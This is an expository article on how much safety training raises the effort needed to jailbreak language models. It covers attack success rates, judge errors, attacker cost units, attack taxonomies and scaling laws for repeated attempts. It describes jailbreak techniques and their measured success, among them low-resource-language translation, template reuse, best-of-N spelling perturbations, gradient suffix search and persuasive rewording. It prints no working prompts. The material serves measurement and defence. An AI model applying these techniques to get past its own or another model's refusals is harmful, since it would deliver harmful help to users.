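# How safety training effort relates to robustness against simple and multi-step adversarial prompts

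## What are safety training effort and attacker effort?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud. A *jailbreak* is an input or conversation that gets a model to comply with a request its safety training should make it refuse. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, jailbreaking has become more difficult, but users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

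Safety training effort is the data, computing power and staff time developers use to make a model refuse, and attacker effort is the queries, computing power, time and skill attackers use to get round the refusal. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) mentions some evidence that circumventing safeguards is taking fewer resources relative to building and maintaining them. How much a developer's effort achieves therefore depends on how much effort an attacker is prepared to make.

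### Where safety work enters training

Pretraining is the first and largest training stage. The model learns to predict each next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a huge corpus, mostly from the web. Midtraining is the last part of pretraining, when developers change the data mixture and lower the learning rate, which sets how far each example can shift the model's weights (its internal numbers). But *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and the training that follows. Post-training then turns the pretrained "base" model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates sample answers. Preference training on pairs of better and worse answers usually follows, along with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's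 own good answers.

Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI with published data and checkpoints for every training stage, gives an idea of the stages' relative sizes. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of midtraining and another 50 or 100 billion to accustom the model to long documents. Post-training used about 45 billion tokens, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). For the larger Olmo 3 model, everything before post-training took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine. Other developers use far more midtraining data. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a model family with roughly 1.9 trillion tokens of midtraining.

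Developers can do safety work at each of these points. During pretraining, the simplest measure is to filter out harmful text. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, use several alternatives from earlier work. One rewrites a harmful passage to keep the useful facts and explain the danger. Another turns the worst passages into short conversations in which someone asks for harmful help and is refused. A third scatters a warning marker through harmful text so that the model learns to associate the two. When the finished model writes an answer, a search procedure can then drop any continuation in which the marker becomes likely.

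Developers can also add the same material during midtraining. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and worked reasoning into Olmo 3's midtraining mixture, so refusals would fit there too. *ReMiT* (2026) argues that the falling learning rate can consolidate what a model has learned and makes midtraining a natural time to add reasoning skills. If that is right, it may also be a good time to add safety material, though this is an extrapolation.

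In post-training, safety data mostly consists of harmful requests paired with the right response. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes collecting this data by generating several disguised versions of each harmful request and keeping the cases in which the model refuses the plain version but answers the disguised one. It also measures over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, which is a common side effect of safety training. Developers can add filters and monitoring once the model is in use. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats deployment separately from the training stages. This distinction matters because a product's resistance to attacks may come partly from those additions rather than from its model's training.

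*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested successive versions of the smaller Olmo 3 model on harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them. After supervised fine-tuning, the rate for the ordinary assistant was 3.0%. Preference training raised it again, and the final version's rate was 3.9%, compared with 7.6% for the sister model trained to reason at length. More post-training therefore did not always make the model safer. These figures come from one response per request, with no search for a better prompt, so they cover only the lowest level of attacker effort.

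### How a judge turns answers into a success rate

An attack test starts from a list of harmful requests. The attack transforms each request, the model responds, and a specified *judge* decides whether the response counts as compliance. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of requests for which the attack obtains compliance. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because the rate counts successful requests rather than successful attacks, and a request may count as successful if one attack out of hundreds works.

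The judge can be a person, but is usually software. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared three kinds:

- a keyword check, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success;
- a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of responses;
- a language model with written scoring rules, which asks whether the response refuses and how specific and convincing it is.

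They ran eight attacks on three open models. One attack translated the request into a language with little training data. For this attack, the keyword check gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 96.0%, the classifier 62.7%, and the language model 2.7%. On one target, 31 of the 50 selected final responses only translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal phrase nor any help.

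A judge with a respectable overall accuracy can still mislead. Write α for the true success rate, TPR for the share of real successes the judge recognises, and FPR for the share of failures it wrongly passes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected ASR is then

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In their example, two models both have a true attack success rate (ASR) of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. On one model, the judge correctly identifies 90% of the successes but also counts 30% of the failures as successes, which gives a measured ASR of 60%. On the other, its errors are distributed differently and the measured ASR is 46%. The results differ by 14 points even though the models are equally safe. This matters when comparing a safety-trained model with an untrained one, because training changes the style of the answers being scored, which can change the judge's errors.

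Language models used as judges may refuse to grade harmful text. Counting such refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the measured ASR in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) by 7 to 9 points for each defence.

The choice of test requests can also distort the ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one widely used list of 160 "harmful" requests includes a question about tips for using adult dating apps. Answering it raises a model's ASR even though the answer is harmless.

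### What each side spends

Defender effort can be measured in at least four units: tokens of safety text, number of training examples, computation, and hours of human red-teaming (people attacking a model on the developer's behalf to find its failures). These units can't be converted into one another. Latif and colleagues made a small reasoning model safer with only 30 distinct training prompts, but that number understates the effort because every training step required 30 slightly altered copies of the model to answer the prompts and another model to grade the answers. Sam and colleagues trained each of their models on 600 billion tokens, which overstates the safety effort because a developer would have to pretrain the model anyway. Much of the extra effort goes into rewriting the harmful part of the corpus beforehand.

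Attacker effort is usually measured in attempts, conversational turns, computation, working hours, skill and access. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen et al., 2026) favours counting calls to the target model. Every attack without access to the weights must make these calls, anyone can count them, and a provider can limit them or suspend an account that sends too many suspicious ones. The number of calls allowed can change which attack looks stronger. On one Llama model with five calls allowed, an attack that uses a second language model to search for better prompts had a success rate of 60.5%, compared with 43.5% for an attack that tries random variations of the request. With 100 calls, the random attack did better, at 96.0% to 91.5%.

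Counting calls to the target leaves out the attacker's other work. The most successful method in the same comparison needed only 3.9 target calls on average, but it also used a second model to rewrite prompts before sending them. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, therefore add up all the computation an attack uses, including the target, any helper model and the judge. They take the idea from computer security, where a system's *work factor* is the computational effort needed to break it. According to He and colleagues, however, equal computation can mean very different exposure to the target's provider, and outsiders cannot know how much computation a closed model uses.

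Money can serve as a common unit for some kinds of attacker effort, but not all. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the expected dollars an attacker spends before finding a jailbreak that works on a set share of the requests in a field. The estimate assumes the attacker tests a ready pool of candidates one by one, so it includes the cost of the queries but not the expertise needed to build the pool. Access cannot be priced this way either, because an attack that computes gradients needs the model's weights, which customers of a closed model cannot buy by the query.

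No single unit covers either side, then, and any claim that a model resists "more effort" has to state which kind.

### Harder attacks, longer conversations, more attempts

People often confuse single-turn and multi-turn attacks. A *single-turn attack* fits in one prompt, even if the attacker tries many versions of that prompt. A *multi-turn attack* uses several messages in one conversation, each building on what came before.

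Finding a single adversarial prompt can take a lot of computation. For the gradient-based attack in their comparison, Nguyen and colleagues allowed 250 optimisation steps with batches of 512 candidates, or up to 128,000 candidates in all, and then took one response to the resulting prompt. A log of the final test would contain only one message and one attempt. A long conversation can take a person ten minutes of typing and almost no computation. The length of an attack is therefore separate from the effort it requires, and a model that resists the optimised prompt may or may not resist the conversation.

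Making more attempts is a different kind of effort, because the attacker doesn't have to improve anything. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unaltered request to a Llama 2 model 50 times, with the randomness turned up high, and at least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 31% for one try at the same requests, though with a different judge. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) observes that standard ASR doesn't reflect the number of attempts, because a success counts fully whether it took one query or the whole budget.

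A *static attack* is a fixed set of prompts, while an *adaptive attack* adjusts to the model or defence it faces. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past 12 recent defences more than 90% of the time, although the defences' original papers had reported failure rates near zero. A defence tested only against static attacks has faced little attacker effort, even if the list of prompts was long.

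### The question, stated exactly

Two quantities measure how much safety training improves robustness. The *protection gap* is the attack success rate (ASR) of a comparison model minus the ASR of the safety-trained model at the same attacker effort. The *effort multiplier* is how many times more effort an attacker needs to reach the same ASR after the safety training than before it.

This worked example uses results from Ehghaghi and colleagues, who attacked Tulu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters, before and after post-training, with up to ten queries per request. The last two columns are calculated from those results.

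| Attack | Computation to reach 50% ASR, before (TFLOPs) | After (TFLOPs) | Cost multiplier | Gap at ten queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search for a suffix | 59.3 | 503.6 | 8.5 | 46 points |
| Rewriting by a second model | 11.2 | 72.4 | 6.5 | 21 points |
| Ready-made disguises | 9.2 | 25.7 | 2.8 | 10 points |

Post-training protected this model best against the attack that already took the most effort, and least against the one that took the least. Post-training also has aims other than safety, so the multipliers reflect all of it, not just its safety training. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the first two attacks never reached 50% success within ten queries, so the multiplier has only a lower bound in those cases.

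As attacker effort rises, the protection gap can stay the same, widen or close. Suppose each model's ASR is plotted as a curve against attacker effort. If the gap stays the same, the curves climb in parallel, for example 30 points apart at both ten and a thousand attempts. If it widens, the comparison model's curve rises steeply while the safety-trained model's stays near zero, which would mean that the training hinders determined attackers more than casual ones. If it closes, the safety-trained model's curve starts far below the other and catches up, which would mean that the training has stopped casual attackers but not persistent ones.

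Because ASR cannot exceed 100%, the gap between two models on such a graph can close even when safety training still provides the same protection. Suppose safety training made every attack take exactly ten times as much effort, at every level. With very little effort, attacks would fail on both models and the gap would be close to zero. The gap would widen at moderate effort, then close again once an attacker could put in enough effort to break both models on every request, even though the multiplier was still ten. A closing gap is therefore evidence of failing protection only if the comparison model's ASR is still well below 100%, or if the multiplier itself shrinks towards one.

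The choice of comparison model matters just as much. Measuring what safety work in pretraining adds requires two models that differ in that work but share the same post-training. Sam and colleagues did this by using one standard post-training recipe for every model. Comparing a finished assistant with its own base model, as with Tulu 3, measures the effect of post-training instead.

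## What kinds of attack are there, and what does each cost?

Against Tulu 3 after post-training, the most demanding of the three attacks needed about 20 times as much computation as the least demanding to reach a 50% success rate. Most classifications of jailbreaks ignore such differences and group attacks by why they work, how the prompts read or how someone produced them. Comparing safety training with attacker effort requires grouping the same attacks by how much effort they take.

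### Two ways for safety training to fail

Later classifications often build on an account from 2023. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced jailbreaks to two failures of safety training.

One kind of attack exploits *competing objectives*. A model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions, and refuse harmful requests, so an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing means disobeying an instruction. For example, the prompt can set style rules that an ordinary refusal would break. When Wei and colleagues reversed such rules, GPT-4 gave no harmful answer to any request in the test set.

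The other is *mismatched generalisation*. Pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training, so a model learns skills that its safety training didn't address. For instance, large models had learned to read text in a common computer encoding, but their training probably included no examples of refusing an encoded request.

Attacks built on these two ideas got GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 to answer all 32 requests taken from the developers' own red-teaming, and more than 96% of the requests tested overall. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success, even if it wasn't useful. Both models are long out of date, and so are these rates, but the explanation has held up better. It implies that a larger model with the same kind of safety training won't be safer, and may be less safe, because it gains skills that the training doesn't cover.

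If mismatched generalisation is right, the range of safety training matters at least as much as the amount. In *Beyond Routine Compliance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model on 5,000 examples, half of them openly harmful requests and half sensitive but harmless ones, with no jailbreaks. On WildJailbreak, a benchmark of disguised requests, the judge flagged 83% of responses both before and after the training. On another benchmark the rate fell from 59% to 38%, so the training carried over to some attacks.

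The researchers also trained the original model on 72,000 trick questions, fewer than 1% of which they had categorised as safety-related. That brought the WildJailbreak rate down to 72%. The two runs differed in size and training method, so they aren't a clean comparison. Still, the result suggests that the model's problem was partly that it didn't see through disguised requests, not only that it lacked rules about harm.

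*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends the idea to combinations, hypothesizing that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed when combined, because the combination is further from anything in the safety training. If so, an attacker can create a new attack with little effort by joining two old ones.

### What later classifications sort by

Some classifications group attacks by surface form. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) divides techniques by the level of language they alter, from spelling through vocabulary and grammar to meaning and use in context. It classifies the attacker's intended harm separately, since one technique can serve many harms. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) stays closer to Wei and colleagues and looks at which domains of language a model's training covered.

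Others classify attacks by mechanism. MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks, uses a taxonomy of four families, eight categories and 17 mechanisms. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) assign each attack to exactly one mechanism so that auditors can check what a benchmark covers. This is useful for counting attacks, though real attacks often combine several techniques. The taxonomy also leaves out multi-turn attacks and those that rely mainly on social engineering, where a person's time and skill matter most.

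Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, ran attacks from this taxonomy on eight open-weight models. Role-play and templates drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and prompts that asked for the answer in a fixed structure did so 32.8% of the time. Encoding tricks, direct orders to ignore the rules, and small changes to the wording each drew unsafe responses between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time.

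The ranking is more trustworthy than the attack success rates (ASRs) themselves. In calibration, the automated judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses. By the formula in the previous section, the same error rate on the benchmark would make any measured ASR at least 37.9%, but the overall ASR under attack was only 18.7%. The judge's error rate on safe responses must therefore have been lower on the benchmark, and nobody knows whether it was equally lower for every type of attack.

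*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) describes a red-teaming challenge in which human attackers used impersonation or fictional scenarios in 51% of the adversarial dialogues. Success rates varied less across the seven attack families than popularity did, from 9.4% for encoding and obfuscation to 17.2% for a family labelled data poisoning. The other four families are persuasion, privilege escalation, cognitive overload and goal conflict. Automatically optimised triggers have a separate label because they differ from the seven families in how they are produced, not in how they act on the model.

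How the attacker produced the prompt is the main criterion for Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, whose benchmark later became known as JailbreakRadar. They ask whether the attacker changes the original question at all and, if so, by what means. This sorts 17 methods into six families:

- prompts that people wrote and shared online;
- obfuscation, such as encoding or translation;
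- automated search that usually starts from an existing jailbreak;
- repeated revision using feedback from the target;
- prompts written by a model fine-tuned for the purpose;
- the original question with altered generation settings.

They also record whether each method needs the target's weights. This comes closest to classifying attacks by the resources they need, but it still groups fast and slow methods together. The feedback family includes a gradient search that took 2,162 minutes on the full set of 160 questions and a method that took 701 minutes, which uses a second model to rewrite the prompt and doesn't need the target's weights.

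Their success rates need careful interpretation because the eight models answered 41% of the questions with no jailbreak. That baseline is high because the list includes topics such as political activities, where the models answered 86% of plain questions. The judge is also a weak point. Chu and colleagues found that it matched human labels on about 95% of 640 responses, but Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judging methods on other data and found this one noticeably less accurate than the best. Mu ran it with a different underlying model, so the two results don't directly conflict.

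### The same attacks, sorted by cost

This table runs roughly from the least preparation to the most. Its last two rows mainly consume human time.

| Family | Access and skill needed | Usual unit of cost | What grows with spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Ordinary chat access, no skill | Messages | Number of requests |
| Reused template | Chat access and a copy of the template | Prompt tokens | Number of templates tried |
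| Persuasive rewording | Chat access and some skill at writing | Drafts or minutes | Number and quality of framings |
| Repeated sampling | Query access, usually through a script | Calls to the target | Chances of an unlucky response |
| Refinement by an attacking model | Query access, a second model and some programming | Calls to both models, or computation | Rounds of revision and strength of the attacker |
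| Gradient search | Model weights, processors and technical skill | Computation or processor-hours | Search steps and candidates |
| Conversation | Chat access, patience and judgement | Turns or minutes | Length and number of conversations |
| Expert human work | Chat access or more, and specialist knowledge | Paid hours | People, time and new techniques |

Plain requests belong in the table because they sometimes work. In the MLCommons benchmark, they drew unsafe responses 11.1% of the time, but the benchmark's designers had chosen requests that at least two of 12 screening models answered unsafely. An attack's effect is the increase in the unsafe response rate over this baseline.

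Templates take almost no effort to use. Chu and colleagues counted zero preparation time for the shared templates they tested, which averaged 677 tokens, compared with 15 for a plain question. The most successful template got GPT-3.5 to answer 99% of the questions but got Llama 3 to answer none. Trying more templates helps only if the model is vulnerable to one of them.

Obfuscation takes just as little effort, but its success depends on whether the target model can decode the request. Translating requests into Zulu worked 79% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 76% on GPT-4, but no more than 21% on any of the other six models. Maple and colleagues describe a capability threshold below which a model fails to understand the disguised request and responds harmlessly, and above which the attack works unless safety training covers that disguise. A model can therefore become more vulnerable as its capabilities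 improve, even if the attacker's effort stays the same.

Persuasive rewording requires human judgement, because someone has to find a reason that fits the request. Refinement by an attacking model replaces some of that judgement with computation. The attacking model reads the target's reply, sometimes with a score from a judge, and writes another version of the prompt. The attacker can then pay for more rounds or a better attacking model.

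One method in Chu and colleagues' comparison left each question unchanged and sampled 50 responses under different generation settings. It took 341 minutes on the whole question set and reached an average attack success rate of 68% on five open models. The gradient search took more than six times as long and reached 57%. The sampling method needed control over the model's settings, which closed services may restrict. Asking the same question repeatedly doesn't require that control.

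However, that comparison favors repeated sampling, because more attempts give the judge more chances to be wrong. A question counted as answered if any of the 50 responses passed the judge, while the other methods got a single final response. If the judge wrongly passed 2% of failed responses, independently each time, it would credit the attacker with success on 64% of the questions where all 50 responses had failed.

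Gradient search requires the most access, since it uses the model's weights to work out which changes to the prompt make compliance more likely. It also takes more compute. Ehghaghi and colleagues needed 3 to 10 GPU-hours for 200 requests, compared with 0.5 to 1 for templates or rewriting by a second model. But it doesn't require a person who can write a convincing story.

Human effort can't be measured on the same scale. Expert work costs more per hour than ordinary conversation, but it can produce a technique that no automated search was designed to find. How these families of attack rank depends on what the attacker lacks. Someone with spare time and no programming skill will find conversation easier than gradient search, but a laboratory with idle processors may not.

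### Costs that someone pays only once

The table assumes that each attacker starts from scratch. Many don't. Suppose finding an attack costs *F*, each use costs *v*, and people use it *n* times with a success rate of *p*. The average cost of a success is then

(*F*/*n* + *v*) / *p*.

When someone runs a long search for a single request, *F* is nearly the whole cost. Once the prompt is public, the cost to everyone else is only *v*/*p*. The same attack can therefore be a gradient search for the person who found the prompt and a reused template for someone who copies it.

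Reusing a fine-tuned prompt writer spreads its training time over more prompts, but this doesn't help if the success rate, *p*, is too low. In Chu and colleagues' comparison, producing 160 prompts took 1,324 minutes, all but about 40 of which went on training the writer. The average would fall to about 170 minutes per batch over ten such batches, and to about 53 over a hundred. However, the prompts succeeded only 34% of the time on the five open models, which is less than those models' average for plain questions. Chu and colleagues used a very small model as the writer.

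Search methods also rely on earlier human work. The most successful method in the comparison, with an average ASR of 85%, started from an existing adversarial template and randomly varied a suffix. Its measured running time of 513 minutes doesn't include the time someone spent writing the template.

An attacker can also develop a prompt on one model and use it on another. Chu and colleagues developed prompts on Vicuna, a weakly protected open model, and tried them on seven others. Prompts from one search that requires access to a model's weights succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on average on the other models. Plain questions succeeded 39% of the time on those models. The same search reached 82% on PaLM 2, a closed model on which nobody outside Google could have run it. Prompts from the gradient search averaged 34%, worse than plain questions. Transfer can let an attacker do without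 the target's weights, but the attacker may have to try several targets or methods to benefit.

Copied attacks take little effort, but they also go out of date. Chu and colleagues repeated their tests every two weeks, and the shared templates largely stopped working after an update to GPT-3.5 in February 2024. Methods in which a second model revised the prompt stayed fairly stable. The templates' familiar wording also makes them easy for filters to detect. One lightweight classifier cut the success of nearly all attacks that started from an existing jailbreak to about zero, while one of the rewriting methods still succeeded 59% of the time.

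How much safety training hinders attackers depends on whether they have to find a jailbreak or can reuse one. If training makes finding a jailbreak take ten times as much work, the first attacker faces all of that increase. Later attackers face it only if the prompt stops working and somebody has to search again. Developers can therefore use safety training against people who search for new jailbreaks, and updates that block known prompts against people who reuse them.

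Maple and colleagues withhold the MLCommons prompts, reusable templates and code for two reasons. Releasing them could reduce the effort and expertise that misuse requires, and developers could train models against the published prompts, raising their scores without making them more robust in general. Because withholding this material leaves outsiders less to check, MLCommons offers controlled access to auditors and trusted researchers.

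Some companies have begun to consider reuse when they rate a jailbreak's severity. The scoring system in 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* gives weight to how many models and vendors a technique affects, and to whether it works on more than one kind of prohibited content. In 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a severity framework when it redeployed its Claude Fable 5 model. According to Quartz (2026), Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the companies working on it. SecurityBrief UK describes a scale for cyber jailbreaks, from CJS-0 to CJS-4, based on the capability an attacker gains, the breadth of that gain, ease of weaponisation and discoverability. The last two roughly correspond to the effort of using an attack and the effort of finding it. For example, a prompt that took weeks to find but that anyone can paste would score high on ease of weaponisation and low on discoverability.

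## How is robustness measured as attacker effort rises?

The simplest way for an attacker to spend more is to send the same request again. Suppose a model complies with probability *p* each time, and each attempt is independent of the others. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

ASR = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Now suppose safety training cuts *p* from 0.10 to 0.01 on every request in a test.

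| Attempts per request | ASR before training | ASR after training | Protection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 1.0% | 9 points |
| 10 | 65.1% | 9.6% | 56 points |
| 25 | 92.8% | 22.2% | 71 points |
| 50 | 99.5% | 39.5% | 60 points |
| 100 | about 100% | 63.4% | 37 points |
| 500 | about 100% | 99.3% | 1 point |

The gap between the ASRs before and after the training peaks near 25 attempts and has almost vanished by 500. Testing only 1 and 25 attempts would therefore suggest that the training helps most against persistent attackers, while testing only 25 and 500 would suggest the opposite. By contrast, the training multiplies the number of attempts needed to reach any target ASR by about 10.5, because the ratio always equals log(0.90) / log(0.99). For example, reaching 50% ASR takes 6.6 attempts before the training and 69 after it.

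Whether protection seems to fade can depend on the measure used, and which measure matters depends on what limits the attacker. A provider that suspends accounts after 25 suspicious requests gets nearly the full benefit of the gap. Someone running an open model at home can make 500 attempts overnight, and for them the training only makes the attack take ten times as long.

### Why the last requests take so long

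Requests in a real test set have very different values of *p*. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows how this variation changes the average curve.

Suppose *p*, the chance that a single attempt breaks a given request, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across requests. The share of requests still unbroken after *k* attempts is 1/(*k* + 1), which is about 9% after ten attempts, 1% after a hundred and 0.1% after a thousand. If every request had a *p* of 0.5 instead, ten attempts would leave only 0.1%. The unbroken share falls more slowly in the first case because early attempts break the easy requests and leave the hard ones. A curve like the first, where multiplying the attempts by ten divides the unbroken share by about ten, is a *power law*.

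More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law with exponent *b* when the density of requests near *p* = 0 behaves like *p*ᵇ⁻¹, and (under mild conditions) only then. A small *b* means that many requests are almost unbreakable. They checked this on 159 requests from HarmBench, a widely used benchmark of harmful requests. Each request followed the simple formula, while the averages for most models followed a power law. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every request broke within the allowed attempts, so it had no nearly unbreakable requests to slow the average down.

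The attack data came from Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Their method sends each request many times, with random changes to the spelling and capital letters, until a response passes the judge. One plain request got a harmful answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.6% of the time. With 100 altered versions the ASR was 41%, and with 10,000 it was 78%. Those models are now old, but the shape of the curve is still of interest. For most of them it roughly followed

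−log(ASR) = *aN*⁻ᵇ,

where *N* is the number of attempts, *a* sets the starting level and *b* sets how fast the attack improves. Once the ASR is close to 100%, −log(ASR) is nearly the same as the share of requests still unbroken.

Hughes and colleagues found that *b* was similar for many models, while *a* varied a lot. If safety training raises *a* and leaves *b* unchanged, it multiplies the effort an attacker needs by (*a* after / *a* before)^(1/*b*), whatever the target ASR. With a *b* of 0.3, for example, doubling *a* means that reaching any given ASR takes about ten times as much effort. If training changes *b*, the multiplier grows or shrinks as the attacker's effort rises. The similar values of *b* across models suggest that training leaves *b* unchanged, but the study didn't compare one model before and after safety training.

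An attack can remain cheap even when its cost is multiplied by a constant factor. With 100 attempts per request, the attack on GPT-4o cost $9 and reached a 50% attack success rate (ASR), so a tenfold multiplier would have raised the cost to about $90.

Attempt counts are also comparable only when the attempts are of the same kind. On three models, sending 500 randomly altered versions of a request did 3.5 to 22 times better than resending the plain request 500 times. Combining the random changes with a long prompt full of example answers cut the number of attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6,000 to 274.

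### Later revisions of the law

Hughes and colleagues used the published law to predict the attack success rate of text attacks after 10,000 attempts from the results of 1,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. They consistently underestimated the rate for the models that ended up most vulnerable.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, modelled the spread of *p* directly, using a flexible family of curves called Beta distributions. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the ASR at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline method. Their model still produces a power law, which follows from the Beta distribution.

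A second revision comes from Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), who argue in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* that the share of unbroken requests falls as a power law when the text an attacker adds to the prompt has a weak effect, and exponentially when the effect is strong. They compared the theory with attacks that search for such text on several open models. If they are right, a better prompt changes the shape of the curve as well as its starting point.

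In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) rejects both the fixed power law and the change to an exponential law. He tried each of 400 requests up to 10,000 times on two Qwen assistants, with random changes each time. Most of these changes added noise inside the model, which requires access to its weights. In his account, the logarithm of *p* roughly follows a bell curve across requests. Extremely hard requests are then rarer than a power law implies, and the exponent keeps rising, from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between a hundred and a thousand attempts.

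Part of that rise comes from the choice of quantity. Biroli tracks the share of unbroken requests, while Hughes and colleagues used −log(ASR), and the two coincide only once most requests have been broken. The drift at small budgets therefore isn't evidence against the original law. The forecasts are better evidence against it. Biroli's curve, fitted to 100 attempts, predicted the unbroken share at up to 10,000 attempts with a typical error of no more than a factor of 1.2. The Beta method was off by up to a factor of two, and a plain power law by up to a factor of 20.

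He attributes the exponential stretch to small test sets. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once attacks have succeeded on all the others, the curve for the whole set is the curve for that one request, which is exponential. A larger set would delay the change to an exponential curve. But his theory assumes every attempt is drawn in the same way, so it doesn't cover searches that improve a prompt step by step. Halder and colleagues' claim about strong added text therefore remains open.

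Biroli's fitted values also bear on whether protection shrinks. For a typical request, the fitted *p* is about 49% on the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model and 1.2% on the finished assistant, a 40-fold drop. Post-training also widened the differences between requests. The drop was about ninefold for requests one standard deviation easier than typical and about 170-fold for those one standard deviation harder. An attacker would therefore face a small multiplier if the easy requests were enough, but a large one if they wanted nearly all of them.

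On these figures, protection against random repetition grows with effort. But Biroli set the noise strength separately for each model, and the judge used for these fits flagged many harmless answers, so the exact factors are unreliable. The increase in spread is more interesting because it means a defence can look worse than another at ten attempts and better at ten thousand.

All these laws describe how a given model fails as attempts increase. Canale (2026) points out in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* that they are not laws about model size, and that work comparing attackers' and defenders' computation across model sizes is separate.

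### Counting computation instead of attempts

Ehghaghi and colleagues add up the work of the target, any helper model and the judge, using the approximation that a model with *N* parameters needs 2*NL* arithmetic operations to process *L* tokens. Each step of gradient search also includes 128 trial versions of a suffix, plus a gradient calculation that they count as three more passes through the target.

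The *risk-compute curve* plots the average computation spent per request against the share of requests broken (the attack success rate, or ASR), with one point for each permitted number of steps. The attack stops at the first success, so easy requests use less computation. The curve gives the computation needed to reach 50% ASR, in TFLOPs (trillions of operations). If the attack never reaches 50%, the value is infinite.

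They add a second measure, average efficiency, because infinite values can't be ranked. It is meant to measure the risk an attacker gains per TFLOP. The printed formula divides the area under the curve by the largest amount of computation, which would give the curve's average height, so the reported values are best read as risk per TFLOP, the stated unit. After supervised fine-tuning of Tulu 3, for example, neither gradient search nor rewriting reached 50%, but rewriting was seven times as efficient as gradient search.

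The compute totals warrant some caution. Based on the average text lengths in the paper, one call to the eight-billion-parameter judge should take about 32 TFLOPs, but the paper reports only 9.2 TFLOPs to reach 50% on the Tulu 3 base model with ready-made disguises. Comparisons between models under the same attack are safer than the totals. The judge also accounts for most of the compute in a disguise attack, and an attacker who reads the answers wouldn't need the judge.

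Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten models from three families with up to ten steps per request. They repeated every run with ten random seeds on 200 HarmBench requests and 100 from a second benchmark, JailbreakBench. For Tulu 3, they measured every stage of post-training. These are the attack success rates on HarmBench after ten steps:

| Tulu 3 stage | Gradient search | Rewriting | Ready-made disguises |
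|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Preference training | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning | 54% | 79% | 90% |

Supervised fine-tuning gave the model its best resistance to all three attacks, but later training stages removed much of it. Measured in computation, the multiplier against ready-made disguises fell from 5.7 after fine-tuning to 2.8 at the end of training. Latif and colleagues, using plain requests sent once, found a drop of less than one point between the fine-tuned and final versions of an Olmo 3 assistant. The models differ, but the contrast suggests that a one-attempt test can miss most of the resistance lost in later training.

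Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest two causes. The preference data contains few adversarial examples, and the final stage rewards answers that software can check, which may teach the model to put less weight on refusing. They didn't test either explanation. A training budget may need to cover protecting the early post-training safety data during the later stages.

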